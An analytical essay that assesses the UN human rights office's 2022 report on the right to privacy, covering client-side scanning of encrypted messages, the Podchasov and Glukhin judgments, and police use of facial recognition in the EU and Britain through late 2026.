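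Large platforms have long scanned images on their servers and reported suspected abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. The center received 29.4 million reports in 2021. It sent 102,842 to Britain's National Crime Agency, and 20,038 of those went to local police forces, where they started or contributed to investigations. That year, British police arrested or formally interviewed more than 6,500 people over child abuse offences, and the authorities safeguarded more than 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson acknowledge that they cannot tell from the data how many of these results came from platforms' reports. But server scanning stops working when a service adopts end-to-end encryption, so some of these leads would disappear.

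Sharing old images is also only one of the seven kinds of harm that Levy and Robinson describe. Offenders persuade children to send explicit pictures and then blackmail them for more, and some pay to direct live abuse over video. For grooming, Levy and Robinson propose a language model that runs entirely on the child's phone. If a conversation looks dangerous, the software warns the child and suggests reporting it to a moderator. OHCHR's objections are much weaker here, because a false alarm gives the child an unnecessary warning but sends nothing to the company unless the child reports the conversation.

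Human rights law also gives governments some support. The Committee on the Rights of the Child, the UN experts who monitor the children's rights treaty, has not ruled out detecting abuse material in encrypted messages, though it requires strict limits. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights found that Finland had violated a 12-year-old boy's right to private life by protecting confidentiality so strictly that the police could not identify whoever had posted a sexual advertisement in his name. However, that case concerned identifying one person after a known offence, which is very different from searching everyone's messages.

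### Everyone's messages and the problem of false alarms

OHCHR's basic objection is that mandatory general scanning affects everyone who uses modern communications, whether or not they are suspected of a crime. Supporters can answer that most users lose no privacy because their phones report nothing about them. Abelson and colleagues, who compare general scanning to an automated wiretap on the whole population, reject this argument because users cannot check what the software is looking for.

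OHCHR also argued that even a highly accurate scanner will inevitably produce frequent false positives. As an illustration, suppose a service carries 10 billion messages a day, one in a million contains abuse material, and the scanner detects 90 percent of those. The scanner would correctly flag 9,000 messages a day. The number of false alarms would be about 10 billion multiplied by its false-positive rate.

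| Illustrative error rate | False alarms per day | Correct alarms per day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 9,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 9,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10 | 9,000 | 99.9% |

Abelson and colleagues use the example of a scanner that wrongly flags one in a thousand innocent messages. Even at that rate, fewer than one alarm in a thousand is correct.

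The result depends heavily on the error rate, which OHCHR did not discuss. Levy and Robinson describe the false-positive rate of PhotoDNA, a widely used tool for recognising known images, as excellent. A threshold of thirty matches, like Apple's, reduces the risk further. At an error rate of one in a million, an innocent person with 10,000 photos has about a 1 percent chance of a single false match, and almost no chance of thirty unless the errors are related. But a threshold also misses offenders who have only a few known images, and it is of little use against grooming, where one conversation can matter. OHCHR's objection is therefore much stronger for new images and text than for known images.

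OHCHR added that false positives would implicate "numerous innocent individuals". Abelson and colleagues were more concerned about the cost of reviewing millions of messages. Human reviewers would presumably clear most innocent people before the police heard of them, but a stranger may still have to look at someone's intimate photo to establish that it is legal.

Some false alarms would be deliberate. Within 48 hours of the publication of Apple's matching code, anonymous programmers had made harmless images with the same fingerprints as other pictures. Someone could send such images to a journalist to get the journalist reported. Levy and Robinson reply that several independent checks come before any referral to the police. These should prevent most wrongful investigations, but the checks themselves are intrusive.

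### Security and wider uses

Scanning software on a phone gives attackers something new to exploit. Abelson and colleagues point to Green Dam, a filter that China ordered computer makers to supply in 2009. It was supposed to block pornography, but it also searched for political terms. A flaw in it let any website a user visited take control of the computer. The danger depends on the scanner's design. A scanner in the phone's operating system could have the same access as police spyware, while Apple's scanner would have had much less. OHCHR did not distinguish between these designs.

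Offenders can also try to evade the scanner. In one experiment that Abelson and colleagues cite, researchers made the scanner miss 99.9 percent of the test images by altering them almost imperceptibly. This weakens the argument that scanning is necessary, since the most careful offenders would escape while everyone else remained under surveillance. Levy and Robinson accept that offenders who exchange images may disable the software, but they point out that a child being groomed has no reason to.

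OHCHR's fourth objection was that governments would later widen the search. The list of fingerprints comes from illegal images, so outsiders cannot simply inspect the originals to see whether someone has added a political photo. Levy and Robinson think this problem is fairly easy to solve. Child-protection organisations in different countries would keep a consistent list, cryptography would show that devices were using it, and auditors would check its contents privately.

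Such a system could expose secret additions, but it could not stop a parliament from openly extending the law. By 2020, EU governments had already discussed scanning for terrorism and organised crime. The weight this objection deserves depends largely on how much one trusts future governments, and OHCHR was most worried about countries with a weak rule of law.

### Are there alternatives?

OHCHR argued that governments often fail to show that restrictions on encryption are necessary, because they have other tools. It listed better-resourced traditional policing, undercover operations, international police cooperation and metadata analysis.

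Metadata analysis is a doubtful alternative to client-side scanning. Records of a person's contacts and movements can reveal an affair, an illness or a journalist's source without anyone reading a message. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2020 that states may carry out general automated analysis of traffic and location data only in response to a serious threat to national security. OHCHR cited this ruling against client-side scanning, but it also prevents EU states from analysing everyone's metadata to find child abusers. Analysing a particular suspect's metadata is easier to justify, but police can do this only after they have identified a suspect.

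Levy and Robinson add that metadata alone rarely provides good evidence. A new account that contacts many children and gets many refusals may belong to a groomer or a spammer. An algorithm's finding that someone is probably an offender gives the police little to justify a search or an arrest. Undercover work can produce better evidence, but officers have to find the offenders first, and it can't reveal every private conversation with a child.

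Recommendation 57(b) allows the authorities to interfere with the encryption of an individual's messages if a court approves and the measure is strictly necessary to deal with serious crime or a serious threat to public safety or national security. OHCHR did not explain how they could do this without weakening encryption for other users. When messages are end-to-end encrypted, the practical way to read them is usually to get into the suspect's device. Police may be able to seize it, but to act secretly they will need the hacking tools whose use OHCHR wanted to suspend.

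### More study or no scanning at all?

OHCHR's recommendation against client-side scanning is firmer than its analysis. In paragraph 28, it wrote that states should not impose general scanning "without further substantial consideration" of the effects on human rights and of ways to reduce the harm. It thought scanning was unlikely to be proportionate without that work. This leaves open the possibility that a better design could pass the legal test. In recommendation 57(b), however, OHCHR told states to avoid requiring general client-side scanning, and it gave no condition for reconsidering.

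Reading the recommendation as a rule for the present, given what was known in 2022, can reconcile the unconditional and conditional versions. But OHCHR wrote "until adequate safeguards" into its moratorium on spyware and could have done the same here. The unconditional version fits better with its objection that scanning affects everyone, which further study would not change, while the conditional version suits its objections about errors and security risks, which engineers might be able to reduce.

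Neither passage clearly covers a company that scans by choice. Apple's plan was of this kind, and the gap has become more important since.

### *Podchasov v. Russia*

*Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned a Russian law that required messaging services to store the contents of all messages for six months and to give the security services whatever they needed to decrypt them. In July 2017 Russia's Federal Security Service ordered Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism-related activities. All six had turned on Telegram's optional "secret chats", the only chats it encrypts end to end. Telegram refused, arguing that it could not comply without a back door that would weaken encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, another Telegram user, challenged the order and eventually took the case to the Court.

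The Court quoted four paragraphs of OHCHR's report and part of a fifth. It used them, along with the EU data protection bodies' opinion, to support Telegram's technical claim and to show the dangers of restricting encryption. It also cited OHCHR's list of alternatives when it answered the argument that encryption obstructs investigations. The Court therefore used the report mainly as evidence about technology and policing, rather than as legal authority.

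The Russian government offered nothing to refute the claim that decryption would affect all users. A government with a more targeted technical proposal might do better. The Court also did not test the alternatives to decryption. It cited a 2016 statement about them by Europol and the EU's cybersecurity agency, although the two agencies conceded there that in some cases the authorities have no alternative to decryption.

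The Court held that the duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it risked forcing providers to weaken encryption for all users. It also found that the law impaired the very essence of the right to private life insofar as it gave the authorities general access to message content without sufficient safeguards. Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, so the judgment matters more for the states that remain, including the United Kingdom and every EU member.

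The judgment does not settle whether those states can require client-side scanning. The Court quoted the EU bodies' warning about "substantial, untargeted access" to content on users' devices, but not paragraphs 27 and 28, where OHCHR argued against scanning. A government could argue that scanning leaves the encryption itself intact. Its opponents could answer that the Court objected to general access to private messages, and that scanning messages just before encryption also gives that access.

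### The EU and the United Kingdom in late 2026

The EU has moved away from the measure that OHCHR criticised. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament and, after years of negotiation, the member states rejected compulsory scanning of end-to-end encrypted messages. The member states' mandate of November 2025 dropped the explicit duty to scan, but critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) saw indirect pressure on companies to scan "voluntarily".

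A temporary exception to EU privacy law allows such voluntary scanning, and Google, Meta and Microsoft are among the companies that use the exception. It lapsed in spring 2026, and in July the EU renewed it until 2028, with an exemption for end-to-end encrypted apps, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

Negotiators are now arguing about the permanent law. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the member states want to make voluntary scanning permanent and fear that authorities would find less abuse material if companies searched only individual users. Parliament prefers compulsory orders that are as targeted as possible. By late November, its negotiators were insisting that searches be limited to individual users and known material, and that a judge approve them. Parliament's position is closer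 to recommendation 57(b), even though it involves compulsion, because OHCHR's main concern was general surveillance.

Encryption is also under negotiation again. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that Ireland, which chairs the member states' negotiations, has proposed removing the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who has long campaigned against the law, writes in the post *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. Negotiators hope to finish on 8 December 2026, but on 2 December a deal was far from certain.

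The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023, which OHCHR cited as a draft bill, lets the regulator Ofcom order a service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse material in private messages. The Act does not exempt end-to-end encryption. Ministers said in September 2023 that Ofcom would use the power only where technically feasible, and Ofcom had not used it by the end of 2025.

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British government can also secretly order a company to maintain the ability to remove encryption. In February 2025 the press reported that Apple had received such an order covering encrypted cloud backups worldwide, and Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new British users. The US director of national intelligence said in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but in October the press reported a new order limited to British users.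 Even this order could conflict with *Podchasov* if it required Apple to weaken encryption for all British users.

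## Facial recognition and the monitoring of public spaces

OHCHR argued that the right to privacy protects people in public places, even though anyone can see them there, and that it also covers what they post openly online.

### Why people have privacy in public

OHCHR argued that surveillance used to be laborious. Following one person around a city took several officers, so the police could do it to very few people, and everyone else had some protection even without a law. Software has largely removed that limit. One officer can now monitor dozens of social media accounts, and a small team can profile thousands. This was OHCHR's answer to the objection that a street camera films only what a passing police officer could see anyway.

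Authorities also combine the data they collect. Footage of a stranger entering a clinic reveals little on its own, but much more if software can identify her and link her to her social media posts and her social security, migration and arrest records.

OHCHR supported its view with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, including *Peck v. the United Kingdom* (2003). A council camera had filmed a man in an English town centre shortly after he tried to kill himself, and the council gave the footage to the media. The Court found a violation of his privacy even though he had been in a public street. But in the paragraph OHCHR cites, the Court also accepted that monitoring a public place with cameras that do not record does not in itself interfere with private life.

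OHCHR considers that live facial recognition interferes with the privacy of everyone on camera, even if police immediately delete the faces of people they are not looking for, because the software has to process every face before it can discard any. English judges took the same view in a case that Ed Bridges, a campaigner, brought against South Wales Police. But the Court of Appeal added in 2020 that a negligible effect on each passer-by does not become more serious when many people experience it. OHCHR, by contrast, sees the "mass and indiscriminate scale" as a large part of the problem. Much of the dispute over live facial recognition depends on whether the number of people affected makes the interference more serious.

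OHCHR applied similar reasoning to social media. Authorities collect public posts to investigate particular suspects, but also in bulk, to predict unrest, vet benefit applicants or give individuals risk scores. People who post publicly have chosen to be visible, so the argument that they cannot expect privacy is stronger here than in the street, where people cannot easily hide their faces. But the choice is not always free. Since June 2025, the United States has told foreign students applying for visas to make their accounts public. In recommendation 57(c), OHCHR asked for laws that define when authorities may collect and share such material and who authorises and oversees this, but it did not propose a moratorium.

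### Live recognition and later searches

Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into a numerical template and compares it with the templates in a database. The result is a probability that two pictures show the same person, and the user decides how high it must be to count as a match. With a low threshold, the software finds more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones.

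Live facial recognition compares faces on a camera feed with a database, usually a watchlist, as people pass. A later search starts with a stored picture, such as a still from a shop's camera, and looks for the same face elsewhere. Live recognition affects far more people. But police can run later searches on years of footage to reconstruct where someone has been. OHCHR thought these searches could be just as intrusive unless authorities used them with the utmost restraint.

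The software used for later searches can also be biased. In December 2025 the British government published tests of the algorithm that police use to search their national database. At one setting, the algorithm produced false matches in 5.5 percent of searches for black people and 4 percent for Asian people, compared with 0.04 percent for white people. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says police forces will get a new algorithm from 2027 and describes it as free of bias.

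### Clearview AI

When a police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person to Clearview AI's software, it compares the picture with billions of photos that the American company scraped from the internet without asking anyone. It returns similar faces with links to the pages where they appeared, which often reveal a name. Police can therefore find almost anyone whose face is online, including people who have never been arrested and so would not appear in a search of custody photos.

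OHCHR objected that facial recognition services such as Clearview's give states indirect access to tools they could not lawfully have built themselves. Thousands of police agencies had used Clearview's software, and regulators in Sweden and Finland had already found that their police broke data protection law by using it.

Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview 20 million euros in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it 30.5 million in 2024. The fines have been hard to enforce because Clearview has no European office and disputes the regulators' authority. A British tribunal agreed in 2023 that the country's regulator lacked authority over Clearview, but a higher tribunal overturned that decision in October 2025. In a 2022 settlement in Illinois, Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States, but it can still sell to most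 American police forces.

### Do cameras and gunshot detectors work?

A measure that does not work cannot be necessary, so OHCHR's legal argument depends partly on evidence of effectiveness.

OHCHR wrote that the number of surveillance cameras worldwide was "expected to exceed one billion in 2021". The number matches a 2019 forecast by the market research firm IHS Markit, which expected more than half of the cameras to be in China. It is a reasonable indication of scale, but it is a forecast rather than a count, even though 2021 was over by the time of the August 2022 report.

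OHCHR described the research on cameras and crime fairly. In a 2019 review of forty years of studies, the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues found that crime fell by about 13 percent in areas with cameras, compared with similar areas without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and they found no significant effect on violent crime.

OHCHR also says that cities with more cameras do not have less crime, but this point is much weaker. It rests on a comparison by Comparitech, a website that reviews privacy software. Comparitech took its crime scores from a site where visitors rate how safe a city feels. Cities with a lot of crime may install more cameras, which would hide any benefit. OHCHR also considered only prevention, although cameras can help to solve crimes. The criminologist Matthew Ashby found in 2017 that footage had been useful in 29 percent of the crimes recorded on British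 railways over five years.

OHCHR made a mistake about ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts police to possible gunfire. It wrote that the system wrongly identifies sounds as gunshots in 89 percent of cases, but neither of the sources it cites measured this. The figure comes from the MacArthur Justice Center, an American legal advocacy group, whose *ShotSpotter is a Failure. What's Next?* (2022) explains that police found no gun-related crime after 89 percent of alerts in Chicago. Some of those alerts may have been correct, because officers can arrive after a real shot to find that the gunman has left and nobody is hurt.

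OHCHR's other source is the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021). The city's inspectors counted 50,176 alerts, of which 4,556, or 9 percent, led to evidence of a gun crime. Excluding alerts with no recorded outcome raises the share to 11 percent. The deputy inspector general said the study was "not about technological accuracy". The MacArthur Justice Center's *Research Findings* also acknowledges that nobody has tested how often the system mistakes other noises for gunfire. The manufacturer's claim of 97 percent accuracy is unreliable because, according to the center, the company counts every alert as correct unless the police complain.

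Edgeworth Economics (2022), a consultancy that ShotSpotter hired, objected that the 89 percent figure came from a period of protests, exceptional gun violence and the pandemic. The choice of period probably made little difference, because the MacArthur Justice Center found a rate of 90.4 percent over the following year.

The correct figure still supports OHCHR's doubts about necessity, which depend on whether the alerts help the police. Later research also supports these doubts. In the Chicago Justice Project's *What does the science say about ShotSpotter?* (2024), Piza discusses a study of Chicago and Kansas City that found the system neither reduced gun crime nor led to more arrests and convictions.

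### What the surveys of chilling effects measured

OHCHR also argued that surveillance deters people from speaking and protesting, and it gave figures from three surveys.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 475 American adults in the winter of 2014–15. Of those who had heard of the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed, 25 percent said they had changed how they used technology at least somewhat. The writers' association PEN American Center surveyed writers in about fifty countries and found that 34 percent in free countries and 61 percent in unfree ones had avoided a topic, or seriously considered doing so, for fear of surveillance. OHCHR wrote that the share varied with "the country concerned", but PEN's percentages are for groups of countries. In the third survey, by the Norwegian Board of Technology, 39 percent said they would avoid words that the police monitor, which is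 a prediction rather than a report of what they had done.

Self-reports like these can show that many people feel watched. They are much less reliable as a measure of how much people change their behavior, because respondents misremember or give the answer that sounds principled. Writers who worry about surveillance are also more likely to answer a survey about it. All three surveys were about communications surveillance or government surveillance in general, so they provide little evidence about whether cameras keep people away from protests.

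OHCHR cited better evidence in a footnote, a 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, but did not describe it. Penney measured what people did, though only online, and found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Snowden's revelations.

### How the moratorium changed

OHCHR first proposed a moratorium on facial recognition in its 2020 report on peaceful assemblies, and it widened the proposal twice.

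| | 2020, 53(j) | 2021, 59(d) | 2022, 56(g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Facial recognition | Remote biometric recognition | Biometric systems that can identify or classify people |
| Place | Peaceful assemblies | Public spaces | Public places |
| What states should suspend | Use | Use | Sale and use, at home and across borders |
| When the moratorium can end | Authorities show that they comply with privacy standards and that the system has no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects; five further safeguards exist | Same conditions | "Adequate safeguards" exist |

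OHCHR's 2021 request about high-risk AI had already covered sales, so adding them mattered less than the word "classification", which brings in software that estimates a passer-by's ethnicity, gender or mood without identifying them. In 2021 OHCHR had written that emotion recognition lacks a solid scientific basis, which is a better reason for a ban than for a pause. In its review of the Council's autumn 2023 session, ARTICLE 19 called for bans on emotion recognition, arguing that it can never pass the legal test.

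The 2022 version is vaguer about how the moratorium ends. Its recommendations refer to the earlier reports but omit the 2020 report's rule that states should never use facial recognition to identify people taking part peacefully in an assembly.

Recommendation 57(d) allows biometric recognition in public spaces to prevent or investigate serious crimes or serious threats to public safety. Its footnote incorporates the conditions from 2020 and 2021, so the police may use the technology for these purposes only once they have met those conditions. The recommendation is therefore consistent with the moratorium, although a government could easily quote it without the footnote to justify continued use. Police must show that a system does not discriminate before they use it, but some errors appear only in real crowds, and OHCHR did not say whether states may run trials.

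### The police case and the case for a ban

Mark Rowley, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, argues that policing will fail if it cannot use technology to keep pace with criminals, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). In the year to September 2025, his force scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests. It counted only ten false alerts among about 2,000, so false alarms are a much smaller problem here than in message scanning. However, eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black. Ten cases are too few to establish bias, but OHCHR would allow the technology only if discriminatory effects "can be excluded".

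At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or registration rules, according to the Home Office. Supporters can reasonably say that officers would not have recognised the seven in a crowd. But police did not arrest the other 79, and stopping them looks more like routine supervision than the investigation of a serious crime.

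In June 2021, more than 170 organisations, including Amnesty International and Access Now, called for a worldwide ban on biometric recognition that enables mass or discriminatory surveillance. They argued that no safeguard could fix the technology, and that greater accuracy would only make it better at tracking people. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* also calls facial recognition disproportionate in itself and asks for broad bans on its live use.

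Some British groups ask for less. Liberty told the Home Office that it wanted a law inspired by the EU's AI Act. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, asked for a pause in the national roll-out of 40 vans with live facial recognition until the government had decided on the rules.

A total ban would also give up arrests for rape and kidnapping, so its supporters have to explain why strict limits could not preserve those arrests. Their best answer is function creep. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes how the British government already uses live facial recognition for administrative immigration enforcement, which need not involve a criminal offence. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group for EU citizens in Britain, warned that errors in official records could lead officers to the wrong people.

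### Croydon

The Metropolitan Police tested static cameras in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. It mounted them on street furniture such as lampposts and monitored them remotely, with officers nearby to stop anyone who matched the watchlist. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people who passed.

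In paragraph 52, OHCHR asked states to limit public surveillance to specific places and times, for instance when evidence indicates that a crime is likely. The pilot met the limit on place fairly well. Six months is a long time, although the force had said that it would use the cameras only during operations. The force now plans to put static cameras in the West End and Soho, and if it keeps adding districts, surveillance will gradually cease to be limited to specific places.

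The purpose is harder to judge. The people arrested included suspects wanted for rape, kidnap and sexual assault, which are serious crimes, but the Home Office did not say how many of the 173 were wanted for these offences. A watchlist that also covers minor offences would fail OHCHR's test.

The force does well on storage. Its published policy is to immediately delete the template of anyone who does not match, and normally to keep footage for no more than 31 days.

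The pilot lacks the independent authorisation that OHCHR wanted for such deployments, because in London a senior police officer approves them. The government's evidence that the pilot worked is also incomplete. The Home Office reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent compared with the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21 percent. Without figures for a similar area that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused.

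### The law in late 2026

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited police from using live remote biometric identification in public, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a sentence of at least four years. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The Act also bans building face databases by untargeted scraping, which was Clearview's method.

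These exceptions are close to recommendation 57(d). But the prohibition on live identification covers only use, so European companies can still sell the systems abroad, contrary to recommendation 56(g). It also does not cover later searches of recorded images, which the Act regulates less strictly. In 2025, for example, Hungary passed a law that let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned Pride events. Attending is a minor offence, so the exceptions for live use would not apply, but police could try to avoid the prohibition by checking photos afterwards.

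The European Court of Human Rights' July 2023 judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* makes such a search hard to defend. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of this on Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration. Russia did not explain how the police had found him so quickly, and the European Court accepted that they had used facial recognition, first on the pictures and then live in the metro.

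The Court found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. He had committed a minor offence and endangered nobody, and Russian law set almost no limits on the technology. The Court required a high level of justification for facial recognition, and the highest for live use. *Glukhin* rules out identifying peaceful protesters in this way, but the Court declined to decide whether the technology is acceptable in general, which leaves room for uses such as searching for a rapist in Croydon.

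British police still have no specific law on facial recognition. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's use of it unlawful, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The Home Office announced on 4 November 2026 that it would legislate and create a watchdog able to seek court injunctions against forces that break the rules. Police would use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be present in an area. A busy city centre would nearly always meet that condition, and the announcement did not limit use to serious crime. The law would also cover other public bodies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

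William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics and cameras, welcomed the plan but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), dated 17 November, he was still waiting for the government to put the bill before Parliament. Meanwhile, the government is increasing the number of vans from 10 to 50, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*.

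By the end of 2025, the US Congress had not passed a law specifically regulating federal agencies' use of facial recognition. That year immigration agents began using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets an officer photograph someone in the street and compare the face with government databases. According to an internal document that the news site 404 Media obtained, people cannot refuse the scan, and the government keeps the photos for 15 years, even those of citizens. The immigration agency also renewed its business with Clearview.
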